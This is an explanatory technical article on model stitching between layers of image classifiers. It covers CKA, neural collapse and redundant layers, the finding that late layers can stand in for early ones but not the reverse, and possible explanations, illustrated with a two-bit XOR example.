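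| After residual block | Image | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe error | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

By this standard, distant layers clearly hold different information, but neighbouring layers often don't. For blocks 3 and 4, and for blocks 7 and 8, the error changed by only 0.01.

Some of this improvement may need no training. In a small untrained network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio's probe's error fell from 8% on the raw image to 2% on the random features. Digits are an easy case, but the result is another reason to compare a stitched network with one whose sender has random weights.

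The reversible network shows most clearly that usable and recoverable information are separate. Jacobsen and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to its blocks, using 100 ImageNet classes, and accuracy rose with depth much as it did in an ordinary ResNet. No information was lost between the first block and the last, so the increase came entirely from rearrangement. The last layer still held all of the image's detail, but classification required little of it. Accuracy there dropped significantly only when they kept about 200 or fewer of the directions with the most variance.

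### Class clusters in late layers

As the class becomes easier to read, the activations for images of the same class move closer together. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described the extreme form of this, which they call neural collapse, in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. If training continues after the network stops making mistakes on its training images, the last layer's activations gather at one point per class, and these points spread out evenly.

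Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, looked for neural collapse at earlier layers of three image classifiers, using five datasets. Spread within classes fell steadily over the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class averages kept growing through the deeper layers. On the simple datasets MNIST and SVHN, picking the class with the nearest average gave the network's own answer well before the last layer. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, that happened only in the final layers, and spread within classes barely shrank. All these measurements used training images, so they may overstate how tightly new images cluster.

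Researchers have reported both steady and uneven improvement in class separation across layers. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) cites experiments in which a measure of separation improved by about the same factor at every layer. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) reports steady improvement only on simple data. On CIFAR-10, some layers left separation unchanged or temporarily made it worse. The studies use different measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but they give no reason to expect that each layer always improves separation by a similar amount.

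Complete collapse would make late layers hard to tell apart. If two layers both placed every image exactly at its class average, with the averages evenly spread, their tables of input similarities would be the same up to scale, so the CKA between the layers would be 1, whether they came from one network or two. The intermediate layers Parker studied were only partly collapsed, but partial collapse would still push the deepest layers towards the same geometry.

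### Long runs of similar layers

In large networks, similar geometry can extend over many layers. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets of many depths and widths and computed CKA between all pairs of layers within each one. The wider and deeper networks had long runs of very similar layers, mostly in the later part of the network. They call this "block structure", though a run can cover many residual blocks. It depended on the network's size relative to its training data, and narrower networks also had it when trained on fewer images.

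CKA's weighting by variance helps explain these runs, because a single direction accounted for most of the variance within a run. If one direction dominates both layers, CKA is close to $\langle u_1, v_1\rangle^2$, the squared overlap between the two layers' main directions. That direction passed almost unchanged from layer to layer, so CKA between those layers was high. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it, the run nearly disappeared.

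Two years later, the same researchers traced the direction to a small group of images (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*). The images with the largest activations had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in another trained from a different random start. Leaving the most extreme 10% of images out of the comparison removed the run in all three networks they checked, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough. They also prevented runs, without reducing accuracy, by penalizing any layer where one direction held more than 20% of the variance.

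High CKA therefore exaggerated how similar these layers were, because it mostly reflected a tenth of the images or fewer. But the 2020 study has other evidence that the layers were redundant. Probe accuracy hardly rose within a run of these layers, and deleting residual blocks from the middle of the network had little effect on test accuracy. The layers still changed the activations, since their ReLUs switched on and off as they did elsewhere, but these changes contributed little to the network's answer.

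Vision transformers have similar layers for a different reason. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that early and late layers were much more alike in vision transformers than in ResNets, where the layers fell into distinct stages. They also found that what each shortcut carries was much larger, relative to what the block adds, in the transformers. To test whether this was the cause, they trained transformers with the shortcuts removed from one block. The layers before that block then had little similarity to the layers after it. Removing the shortcuts from a middle block reduced performance by about 4%.

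Some arithmetic shows why shortcuts have this effect. Suppose every block adds a vector one fifth as long as the original representation, at right angles to everything already there. Neighbouring layers then have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. The small changes accumulate, but after ten blocks the similarity to the original representation is still 0.85.

### Layers that add nothing

In convolutional networks, we can sometimes predict which layers will be redundant before any training. Each number in a convolutional layer depends on a limited square of the image, called its receptive field, which grows with depth. A layer whose filter is $k$ grid points wide widens the square by $(k-1)d$ pixels, where $d$ is the distance in the image between neighbouring points on the layer's input grid. Each time the network shrinks the grid, $d$ grows by the same factor, so later layers widen the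 square faster.

In *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021), Richter, Schöning and colleagues proposed that a layer stops helping once the previous layer's receptive field covers the whole image. In VGG16, a plain network with 13 convolutional layers, the seventh layer's receptive field is 40 pixels wide. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so the eighth layer should be the first to add nothing, and probe accuracy did level off there. When Richter and colleagues replaced the unproductive layers with a simple classifier, average test accuracy improved in every architecture they tried. For networks with shortcuts, the rule works if one follows the path with the smallest receptive field.

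The redundant layers move when the image size changes. In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) trained the same ResNet-18 design on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to different sizes, which adds no detail:

| Image width | Layers that hardly improved the probes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | the last third | 84.64% |
| 224 pixels | none (work spread most evenly) | 92.79% |
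| 1,024 pixels | the first half | 86.77% |

These figures come from the ImageNet version of ResNet-18, which shrinks the image sharply before its first block, so they don't carry over to versions designed for small images. But they show that a layer's number doesn't determine what the layer contributes, even within one architecture.

Shortcuts can leave layers unused too. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately excessive network of 128 layers with a shortcut past the first half. It trained successfully, but when they probed the skipped half, they found no useful signal.

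### Why redundancy rules out a single partner

Similar layers make a unique match impossible, even between identical networks. Suppose the sender is an exact copy of the receiver, and the CKA between layers 6 and 7 is 0.999. Sender layer 6 then scores 1 with receiver layer 6 and 0.999 with receiver layer 7. The difference of 0.001 is far smaller than any reasonable margin $\varepsilon$.

Separately trained networks have the same problem. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of input similarities, and angles obey the triangle inequality. If receiver layers $j$ and $k$ have a CKA of $c$ with each other, then for any sender layer $i$,

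$$s(i,k) \ge \cos\big(\arccos s(i,j) + \arccos c\big),$$

as long as the two angles add up to no more than 180 degrees. With $c = 0.999$ and a best score of 0.90, the other layer must score at least 0.88. CCA might separate the two layers, since it also counts low-variance directions, but separately trained networks tend to disagree on those.

If deleting a block from the receiver in a stitching experiment barely reduces its accuracy, activations suited to the point just before that block will work almost as well just after it. Two neighbouring columns of the similarity matrix will then have nearly the same scores. Stitching a network into itself can reveal this.

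The runs of similar layers that Nguyen and colleagues found differ between random starts. A layer inside a run closely resembles its neighbours in its own network but has low CKA with the corresponding run in another network. A missing margin can therefore come from redundancy within the receiver, from a real difference between the networks, or from both. Comparing the receiver's layers with each other first helps to tell these apart.

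## What happened when every layer was stitched to every other layer?

Stitching layers at the same depth fills in only the diagonal of the similarity matrix. Hernandez and colleagues filled in the rest by stitching layers at different depths. They found that a late layer of one network could replace almost any earlier layer of another, but an early layer could not replace a late one. They first presented this result in 2022 at the NeurIPS workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better".

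### Every block to every block

The experiment used 16 small residual networks with 10 to 18 layers, all trained on CIFAR-10 to more than 90% accuracy. A ResNet's layer count usually includes the first convolution, two convolutions per block and the final classifier, so these networks have four to eight blocks. That range fits a design with four stages of one or two blocks each, which allows exactly 16 variants with 96 blocks in total.

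Hernandez and colleagues paired every network as sender with every network as receiver, including those with the same architecture, for 256 ordered pairs. For each pair, they stitched every block of the sender to every block of the receiver. With 96 blocks on each side, that takes 96 × 96 = 9,216 stitches, not counting controls.

They trained each stitch for only four epochs, or passes through the training images. Csiszárik and colleagues trained theirs for 30 and saw the scores level off before the end. Some of the low scores might have risen with more training, though the short training doesn't cast doubt on the high ones.

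Most of these stitches also have to change the size of the activation grid. A ResNet-18 built for CIFAR-10 usually starts with a 32×32 grid of 64 channels. Each later stage halves the grid's width and height and doubles the number of channels, so the last stage has a 4×4 grid of 512 channels. A stitch from an early sender layer to a late receiver layer shrinks the grid with a convolution that moves several positions at a time, and eight at a time from the first stage to the last.

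To connect a late sender layer to an early receiver layer, the stitch has to enlarge the grid, which it does by copying each value into a square of neighbouring positions. From the last stage to the first, each value fills an 8×8 square. A 1×1 convolution from 512 channels to 64 has 32,832 trainable parameters, but neither it nor the copying can restore detail that the small grid lacks. The early receiver layers normally work on 1,024 positions, each with its own values. Here they get only 16 uniform tiles, so one would expect them to do badly.

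Controls with untrained networks showed that the stitches in most positions were too weak to learn the task by themselves, so high scores in those positions depended on what the networks had learned.

### A triangle instead of a diagonal

Hernandez and colleagues expected a diagonal pattern, with each layer doing well only at about its own depth. They got a triangle. Let the sender have $I$ layers and the receiver $J$. Joining sender layer $i$ to the point after receiver layer $j$ gave high accuracy whenever

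$$\frac{j}{J} \le \frac{i}{I}.$$

A sender layer can replace any receiver layer at the same or an earlier relative depth. The pattern also appeared when the two networks had identical architectures, where the rule is $j \le i$.

For a pair of unequal length, take a 10-layer sender with four blocks and an 18-layer receiver with eight. Sender block 3 is at relative depth 3/4. Receiver block 6 is at 6/8, which is the same, so the stitch should work there and at every earlier block. Receiver block 7 is at 7/8, so the stitch should do worse. The whole pair looks like this:

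| Sender block | Relative depth | Receiver blocks it should be able to replace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1 to 6 |
| 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1 to 8 |

That is 20 of the 32 possible joins. If the eight-block network is the sender instead, the rule predicts 16. It also predicts that the sender's first block can't replace any receiver block, because 1/8 is less than 1/4. That prediction is probably too strict, since early layers are so easy to exchange that even untrained ones sometimes work. The rule is best treated as a rough description of where the high scores are.

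For two networks with eight blocks each, the rule predicts that 36 of the 64 possible joins will succeed. If only blocks at the same position could be joined successfully, the number would be 8. The 28 additional joins are surprising and include the most extreme case, in which the sender's last block replaces the receiver's first. That stitched network runs all eight of the sender's blocks, followed by the receiver's last seven.

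Hernandez and colleagues also checked the standard ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 and found the same pattern. In the small networks, the two halves of the matrix differ in resizing as well as direction. The stitch mostly enlarges the grid in one half and shrinks it in the other, and the shrinking could be responsible for some of the low scores. At most two blocks of a ResNet-18 share a grid size, so few joins between different depths avoid resizing. ResNet-34 is more useful here because its stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks allow joins across several blocks without resizing.

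Scores could also differ by chance from one stitch to another. Csiszárik and colleagues measured this variation for same-depth stitches in their ten-layer network. For each layer in each of three pairs of networks, they trained 50 stitches from random starting values and 50 from the regression solution. At the first layer, the results ranged from less than half of the receiver's accuracy to nearly all of it. From the third layer on, the runs for any one pair mostly fell within about a percentage point of each other. So a single score at the very start of a network may not be informative, and one margin $\varepsilon$ for the whole matrix is too crude. But chance would scatter high and low scores around the matrix, so it wouldn't explain why the high ones fall on the same side of the diagonal in pair after pair.

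A triangle like this rules out one-to-one correspondence, since most sender layers have no best match that stands out.

### Why earlier experiments didn't reveal it

This is consistent with the same-depth results. When two networks have the same number of layers and are cut at the same layer number, $j/J = i/I$, so the rule predicts stitching to succeed. Bansal and colleagues found that it did, as did Hernandez and colleagues.

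The method does not require equal depths. In Bansal and colleagues' definition, the sender can be any function that turns an input into a list of numbers, and stitching tests whether that list can replace the receiver's first $\ell$ layers. They wanted the stitched network to have the same architecture as the originals. Cutting both networks at the same layer number allows this, because a 1×1 stitch can merge into the neighbouring layer. They also warned that stitching between different architectures is tricky and requires a carefully chosen stitch.

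The triangle does undermine an inference from those results. Bansal and colleagues took low stitching penalties as a sign that two networks have "essentially equivalent internal representations". If one successful stitch were enough to show equivalence, the last block of a sender would be equivalent to every block of a receiver, and all the receiver's blocks would therefore be equivalent to one another. An early sender block should then also work in a late position, but it doesn't.

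A stricter test avoids this problem by counting two layers as a match only if each can replace the other. Under the rule, layer $i$ of network $A$ can replace layer $j$ of network $B$ only if $j/J \le i/I$, and the reverse requires $i/I \le j/J$. Both can hold only if the relative depths are equal, so the triangle shrinks back to a diagonal. In the invented triangle matrix from earlier, sender layer 3 scored 0.91 in place of receiver layer 1, while sender layer 1 scored only 0.30 in place of receiver layer 3. If stitching from the receiver network into the sender network gave similar scores, receiver layer 1 would score about 0.30 in place of sender layer 3, which would rule out a match between those two layers.

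Part of the original expectation still holds, because same-depth layers can replace each other in both directions and distant layers can't. The faster accuracy drops just past the boundary, the narrower the resulting diagonal. If a layer still does fairly well one block too late, immediate neighbours will also pass the two-way test.

### An earlier test across depths

Csiszárik and colleagues had already stitched layers at different depths in 2021, in the appendix to their paper. They took two ResNet-20s trained on the same images in different orders, joined layer $i$ of one to layer $j$ of the other, and trained each stitch on task loss. They described this as a sanity check for stitching.

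The grids in a ResNet-20 also shrink from stage to stage. Csiszárik and colleagues used max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small square, to shrink the larger grids to match. They did not enlarge grids because they considered it questionable to do so without additional information. When two layers' grids differed in size, they therefore stitched from the earlier layer to the later one.

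The stitched networks kept from roughly 50% to about 100% of the receiver's accuracy. In the paper's main experiments, same-depth stitches in ResNet-20s kept at least 80%, so the lowest scores in the appendix presumably come from stitches that skip layers. That agrees with the weaker half of the triangle, although half of the receiver's accuracy is still well above chance with ten classes.

The check left out stitches from a late layer to a much earlier one, which would have required enlarging the grid. The main finding was that these stitches work so well. At most, the check could have included short backward steps within a stage, where the grids already match. A chart of its results could easily look like support for one-to-one correspondence, because it shows what happens when the stitched network skips layers and almost nothing of what happens when it repeats them.

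The high scores in the other half of the matrix show that the receiver can reach the right answer without the missing detail, at least on CIFAR-10. The objection to enlarging grids was still reasonable, because copying values adds no information.

### Two possible explanations

Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that a late layer may keep all the information needed for the task, even if it has lost some of what an early layer normally provides. An early receiver layer usually gets fine detail about edges and textures, but much of that detail may not matter for telling a cat from a truck. If the sender has already extracted the features that matter, the receiver might be able to process them again without much harm. When an early sender layer is stitched to a late receiver layer, however, the network skips processing that an affine stitch can't supply.

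The other explanation is that the stitch learns to produce any activations that make the receiver output the right label, since that is all that training on task loss rewards. With ten classes, it only has to find one kind of activation for each label that the receiver's remaining layers happen to turn into that label. A late sender layer already separates the classes quite well, so the stitch could map each class to one of these activations. The receiver would then give the right answers, but its layers would not be computing anything like what they normally compute.

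In their 2022 abstract, Hernandez and colleagues hypothesize that stitches exploit the receiver by finding representations that differ from those it was trained on but give similar results. They conclude that stitching may not always be an accurate measure of similarity.

The controls with untrained networks don't distinguish between the explanations, because both predict a poor result when the sender is untrained. The controls show that a stitch has trouble extracting class information from random features. But in the exploitation account, the stitch only passes on class information that a trained sender has already extracted.

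The resizing gives some evidence about the most distant joins. If a stitch copies a 4×4 grid up to 32×32 and then applies a 1×1 convolution, its output is constant within each 8×8 tile. The representation that an early receiver layer normally receives varies within those tiles wherever the image has an edge or a texture. No amount of training could make the two match closely, so they must differ at these joins, as the abstract suggests. The difference could still be harmless, just as a coarse picture of a cat is still recognizable as a cat, so this doesn't establish that the stitch is exploiting the receiver.

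### Tests that didn't settle it

Hernandez and colleagues tried three ways to tell the explanations apart and judged the results inconclusive. They compared representations by mean squared error, the average squared difference between two sets of activations. In principle, a small error between the stitch's output and the receiver's usual input would show that the stitch had reproduced that input.

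It is hard to say what counts as a small mean squared error. Activations vary in size from layer to layer, so the same error could be trivial in one layer and severe in another. The measure also gives every activation equal weight, but when Csiszárik and colleagues used direct matching in their ten-layer network, they got significantly better accuracy by giving large activations more weight. Two supplied representations with the same error can therefore work very differently in the receiver.

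Stitches trained to match the expected activations instead of the labels failed to reach high accuracy. This looks like evidence for exploitation, since the high scores seem to depend on allowing the stitch to produce a different representation. But the stitch could fail even if the sender contains the information, because a stitch that only approximates the expected activations may reproduce the large variations and lose small ones that the classifier relies on.

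The failure could also come from training the stitch. Csiszárik and colleagues instead calculated the best-fitting affine map directly. These stitches kept at least 98.7% of the receiver's accuracy between equal depths of two CelebA networks. This somewhat overstates how well the stitches work, because always guessing the most common answers already scores well on CelebA. Still, matching activations can work well when the layers correspond. A low score between distant layers would be more informative if the same procedure had first succeeded at equal depth.

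Finally, Hernandez and colleagues used stitches to generate images that people can inspect. A recognizable object would suggest that the stitch had passed on something meaningful. A strange image is harder to interpret, because networks can respond strongly to patterns that mean nothing to a person. Csiszárik and colleagues noted a related problem with their own pictures of what individual channels respond to, since very different patterns can activate the same channel.

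The result has no settled explanation, but it made other researchers more cautious. *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment* (2025) lists it among the studies that questioned task loss matching, and describes direct matching as the alternative researchers proposed in response. Balogh and Jelasity followed up on the distant-layer result and found that stitches can give the receiver activations unlike any it normally gets.

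### How far the result extends

CIFAR-10 is an easy setting for a stitch that passes on only the predicted class. Identifying one of ten equally common classes takes about 3.3 bits, compared with about 10 bits for ImageNet's thousand classes. With more classes, the stitch would need many more distinguishable signals, and the receiver's early layers would have to keep them separate. Tasks that depend on position, such as outlining objects, would be harder still because a late layer would already have reduced the image to a 4×4 grid.

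The images are also only 32 pixels wide, so enlarging a 4×4 grid discards less of them than it would of larger photographs. Small images can leave some layers with little to add, and redundant layers produce similar scores in neighbouring columns. That could widen the region of high scores without any exploitation.

All the networks were residual networks, whose shortcuts carry a representation forward even when a block contributes little. This may make a receiver unusually tolerant of activations from the wrong depth. The experiment can't show whether a plain convolutional network or a transformer would be as tolerant.

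Accuracy was also the only score for the full set of stitches, and a stitched network can match its receiver's accuracy while making quite different mistakes. For example, two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images may both be right on as few as 80% of them. Csiszárik and colleagues also compared the stitched network's outputs with the receiver's, which can reveal such differences, but their cross-depth check covered only the direction that skips layers.

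The low half of the triangle also depends on the strength of the stitch. In *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, Traft (2026) tried to join very low layers to very high ones on ImageNet, the direction that had failed for the small ResNets. Traft resized the activations by interpolation and replaced the affine stitch with a more complex, nonlinear one. In one case, the lower layers of a ResNet-50 fed the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, an image transformer, and the stitched network was nearly as accurate as the originals.

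Traft wanted to build working networks from existing parts, for which a stronger stitch is useful. But a nonlinear stitch makes layers harder to compare, because it can do some of the processing that the stitched network skips. The boundary at equal relative depth therefore depends partly on the stitches being affine. It marks how far into the receiver a sender's activations can go before the stitch has to process them further as well as convert them to the receiver's representation.

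## Why does a late layer fit an early position more easily than the reverse?

In the small ResNets, late layers fit early positions more easily than early layers fit late ones. Judging by information alone, one might expect the opposite, because an early layer holds at least as much information about the image as any later layer, and late layers have lost detail.

Part of the reason is that feeding an early layer into a late position skips the layers in between, and an affine stitch can't replace their computation. The other part is that the score depends only on class labels, so a late layer isn't penalized for having dropped other details.

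### An example with two bits

Both effects appear in an invented example, a network small enough to work out by hand. The input is two bits, $a$ and $b$, and all four combinations are equally common. The label is $a$ XOR $b$, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. The early layer holds $(a, b)$. The late layer holds $c = |a - b|$, which equals the label and takes two ReLU neurons to compute. The network outputs 1 if $c$ is above ½ and 0 otherwise. The sender and receiver are identical copies of this network.

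To put the late layer in the early position, let the stitch turn $c$ into $(c, 0)$, which is an affine map. The receiver then computes $|c - 0| = c$ and gets every answer right:

| Input and expected representation | Label | Supplied representation | Receiver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

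Accuracy is 100%, even though the receiver doesn't get the expected activations for two of the four inputs. It never receives (0, 1) or (1, 1). *Model Alignment Search* (2025) makes the general point that a successful stitch only has to produce a small set of representations sufficient for the behaviour in question, and in this case two are enough.

In the other direction, the stitch has to turn $(a, b)$ into one number, $g(a,b) = w_1 a + w_2 b + d$. For any choice of weights,

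$$g(0,1) + g(1,0) = g(0,0) + g(1,1).$$

To get all four answers right, both terms on the left would have to be above ½ and both terms on the right at most ½, so the two sides couldn't be equal. An affine stitch can therefore be right on at most three of the four inputs. For example, $g = a + b$ fails only on (1, 1). Training might not find a stitch that gets three right. If the receiver turns $c$ into a probability with the usual logistic function, the cross-entropy is lowest when the stitch ignores both bits and gives each answer a probability of ½.

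Suppose we instead use direct matching, fitting a stitch from $c$ to $(a, b)$ by least squares. When $c = 0$, the bits are (0, 0) or (1, 1), which average (0.5, 0.5). When $c = 1$, they are (0, 1) or (1, 0), which also average (0.5, 0.5). The best stitch therefore outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every input, so the receiver always outputs 0 and is right half the time. A more powerful stitch wouldn't help, because (0.5, 0.5) is the best least-squares prediction of the bits for either value of $c$.

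An affine fit from $(a, b)$ to $c$ does no better. Its best output is 0.5 for every input, which again gives chance accuracy. But a nonlinear stitch could compute $c$ exactly. So the directions that work depend on the stitch and on how we train it:

| | Affine stitch | Unlimited stitch |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | late to early only | both directions |
| Direct matching | neither direction | early to late only |

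For networks with many layers, the top row would become a triangle and a completely filled matrix, and the bottom row would become a diagonal and a triangle pointing the other way. Real networks are less clear-cut because their late layers usually keep much more information than the label. In a network that keeps all the information in its input, like Jacobsen and colleagues' reversible network, an unlimited stitch could match activations in both directions. Still, the example shows that the pattern depends on the experimenter's choices as well as on the networks.

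### From two bits to ten classes

In a real classifier, an affine stitch can do something very similar to sending $(c, 0)$. Suppose the late layer's activations have gathered at one point per class, with the points evenly spread, as they tend to after long training. With ten classes, an affine map can send those ten points to any ten destinations. It could send the cat point to the receiver's early activations for one easily recognized photograph of a cat, and the truck point to those for one photograph of a truck. The receiver would then process only the activations for ten photographs, and it would classify images as accurately as the sender sorts them into clusters.

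A convolutional stitch has less freedom than this, because the uniform tiles in an enlarged grid can't reproduce the early activations of a real photograph. It would have to produce coarser patterns that the receiver still classifies correctly. The argument shows only why high accuracy is possible in this direction, not what trained stitches actually give the receiver.

At the opposite corner of the matrix, the stitch enters after a ResNet's last block, where the receiver has only an averaging step and a linear classifier left. An affine stitch followed by those two steps is itself a linear classifier, so the stitched network can't beat the best linear probe on the sender's layer.

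That limit can be low. Alain and Bengio's probe after block 8 of 16 in a ResNet-50 misclassified 77% of ImageNet images. If we cut that network after block 8 and used a 1×1 stitch to join it to the end of a second ResNet-50, we should expect it to misclassify about three quarters of the images, even if the second network were an exact copy of the first. Low accuracy there is therefore not evidence that the two networks differ.

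When the stitch enters a little earlier, the receiver still has some nonlinear layers left, and these may do part of the missing processing. Accuracy would then fall gradually past the diagonal, and the probe results suggest it would fall more steeply where the skipped blocks do more.

### Stitching as a statement about information

Almudévar and Ortega give a more general account of when stitching should work. Let $Z_1$ be the sender's representation, $Z_2$ the expected representation, and $Y$ the label. They call $Z_1$ perfectly stitchable into $Z_2$ if some stitch gives the stitched network the same cross-entropy as the intact receiver. They then relate this to the condition

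$$I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = 0.$$

The left side is conditional mutual information, which measures how much information $Z_2$ adds about the label once $Z_1$ is known. If it is zero, the sender's layer contains all the information about the label that the receiver's layer contains.

Almudévar and Ortega prove that a perfect stitch exists if $Z_2$ adds no label information to $Z_1$, assuming that the stitch can be any function and that the receiver's remaining layers make the best possible predictions from $Z_2$. The lowest loss achievable from $Z_1$ is then no higher than the lowest achievable from $Z_2$, which the receiver already reaches. The stitch therefore only has to extract the label information from $Z_1$ and put it in a form that the receiver can use.

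They also claim the converse, that a perfect stitch implies $I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = 0$, but their proof has a gap because it infers shared information from equal average loss. Suppose two layers each predict a yes-or-no label correctly on 90% of inputs, with independent errors. Either can replace the other without raising the average loss. But they agree on 82% of inputs, and when they agree they are right almost 99% of the time, so each layer has information about the label that the other lacks. Perfect stitching shows only that the sender's layer holds at least as much information about the label as the receiver's layer, not that it holds the same information.

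Almudévar and Ortega also conclude that two layers match only if each can replace the other. In their example, which compares a single layer's input and output, the layer itself is a perfect stitch from input to output, but a stitch back "likely fails" because the layer loses information. Stitching from early to late is therefore easier in this example, the reverse of what Hernandez and colleagues found. The results differ because the example allows a stitch as powerful as the layer.

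A stitch that maps a layer's output back to its input may be unable to recover the original input, but it doesn't have to if it is scored on labels. It only needs to supply some input that produces the same output, since the network's answer then stays the same. At least one such input always exists, because the network has just used it, so an unlimited stitch could supply one for every output. Within a single network, unlimited stitches therefore get the network's own accuracy in both directions, and any asymmetry in the label score must come from the limits on the stitch.

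Their theory also covers limited stitches. Let $h_2$ be the receiver's remaining layers, $\mathcal{S}$ the permitted stitches, and $\mathcal{L}$ the average cross-entropy. The usable information that $Z_2$ adds to $Z_1$, meaning information that predictors of this limited kind can extract, is then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_2 \to Y \mid Z_1) = \max\Big(0,\; \inf_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}\big(h_2(s(Z_1)), Y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(h_2(Z_2), Y\big)\Big).$$

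This is the stitching penalty that Bansal and colleagues report, with negative values set to zero. In the two-bit example, the penalty for putting the late layer in the early position is 0. In the other direction, with an affine stitch and a receiver whose own predictions are confident, the penalty is about $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, or one bit. By this measure, $c$ adds one bit to $(a, b)$, even though $a$ and $b$ determine $c$. The formula is consistent, but the "information" it measures depends as much on the permitted stitches as on the layers.

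### Testing both directions

Almudévar and Ortega tested their account on 58 image classifiers with 14 architectures, including fully connected networks, small convolutional networks, and three standard ResNets trained on ImageNet. They compared every layer of each network with every layer of the other networks of the same general type and dataset. This made 12,459 comparisons, counting each direction separately and including those that stitched a network into itself.

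They divided the stitched network's accuracy by the receiver's and compared this ratio between the two directions. The most common difference was about zero, which they attributed to neighbouring layers being nearly identical, but many pairs had large differences. They therefore score each pair of layers by the lower of its two ratios.

This confirms, across many more architectures than the small ResNets, that success in one direction often doesn't carry over to the other. It is weaker evidence for the triangle, because the analysis pools all the pairs without separating early-to-late stitches from late-to-early ones. The 58 networks also include only one for each combination of architecture and dataset, so the analysis never compares two networks of the same design trained from different random starts, only different architectures or a network with itself.

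Taking the lower ratio helps reject one-sided matches, but it can also reject pairs of layers that hold the same label information. In the two-bit example, the early and late layers are equally informative about the label, yet with affine stitches their lower ratio is at most 0.75.

Almudévar and Ortega also varied how flexible the stitch was. They fitted the expected activations with approximately orthogonal maps (rotations and reflections), then with orthogonal maps that could also rescale by a single factor, and finally with affine maps. For each pair of layers, the less restricted map explained more of the variance, as expected, because each kind of map includes the one before it. So a narrow diagonal found with orthogonal maps could widen with affine ones, without any change to the networks.

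In their data, when the stitch explained nearly all of the variance in the receiver's activations, the stitched network almost always kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy. But accuracy was often just as high when the stitch explained little of the variance. The two-bit example is an extreme case, since the late layer gives perfect accuracy in the early position while explaining none of the variance in $(a, b)$.

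### Easier labels make more layers match

The difficulty of the task matters too. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two layers hold the same information about a detailed label, they also hold the same information about any coarser label computed from it. For example, if both layers give the same probabilities for oak, maple and pine, they must give the same probability for "tree", which is the sum of the three. The reverse doesn't follow, since two layers could give the same probability for "tree" but different probabilities for each kind of tree. In the extreme case, the detailed label is the whole input, and two layers that hold the same information about it also hold the same information about every task that depends only on the input.

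Almudévar and Ortega tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 superclasses. They took networks trained on the 100 classes, froze their layers, and trained a new linear classifier for the 20 superclasses, so only the task changed. Pairs of layers scored higher on the 20 superclasses than on the 100 classes, apart from a few exceptions among the highest scores, which they attribute to noise in training the stitches.

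Some of that increase would appear even if the stitch passed on no useful information. Guessing is right 5% of the time on the coarse task, which has 20 equally common classes, but only 1% of the time with 100 such classes. This mainly affects the scores of poorly matched layers, so the results for well-matched layers are better evidence for the rule.

The rule means that a successful join on CIFAR-10 doesn't guarantee success on a finer task. But a finer task wouldn't necessarily shrink the triangle, because networks trained to separate more classes have to keep them apart in their late layers. A late layer might therefore still hold all the information needed to score well.

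A clearer test would use a sender trained on the 20 superclasses and a receiver trained on all 100 classes. The sender could do its task without distinguishing oaks from pines in its late layers, so those layers should do worse than its early layers when they replace an early receiver layer. Successful stitches might then fall closer to the diagonal, between layers of similar depth. Bansal and colleagues' results fit part of this prediction, since the early layers of a sender trained only to tell animals from objects still worked in a ten-class classifier.

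Task difficulty also affects the other half of the matrix, where early layers are stitched into late positions. In Alain and Bengio's experiment on handwritten digits, a linear probe on the raw pixels was wrong only 8% of the time. An early layer could therefore stitch well into a very late position, because the skipped layers would have little left to do. Almost every pair of layers would score high, and the ease of the task would explain this better than similarity between the layers.

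### Letting the stitch do more

Early-to-late joins may fail because the stitch is too weak. If so, a stronger stitch should make them work, as it did when Traft joined a ResNet-50 to Swin-Tiny through a nonlinear adapter. An early layer can therefore work in a late position without retraining either network, provided the stitch can do some nonlinear processing.

Traft also used bottleneck adapters to save computation. A bottleneck adapter compresses the channels into a smaller number, applies a nonlinear function, and expands them again. The first stage of a ResNet-50 produces 256 channels, and the last stage of Swin-Tiny uses 768. An affine 1×1 stitch between them would have 197,376 trainable parameters. A simple bottleneck with 64 channels in the middle would have 66,368, about a third as many, but could compute functions that no affine map can.

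The number of trainable parameters in a stitch is therefore a poor guide to what it can compute. In the two-bit example, an affine map from $(a, b)$ to $c$ has three parameters and can't solve the task, while a stitch with two ReLU neurons has nine and can. Adding parameters to the first stitch wouldn't help if it remained affine, because any affine map from these two bits gets at least one of the four inputs wrong.

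High accuracy with a nonlinear adapter doesn't show how much of the processing the adapter did and how much the borrowed layers did. For example, an adapter could connect the first 3 of the ResNet-50's 16 blocks to the last 2 of Swin-Tiny's 12. In Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, a linear probe after block 3 still got 88% of images wrong, so most of the improvement would have to come from the adapter and the two Swin blocks. The adapter might do nearly all of the remaining processing and give Swin an almost finished answer, or it might do just enough for Swin's blocks to do the rest.

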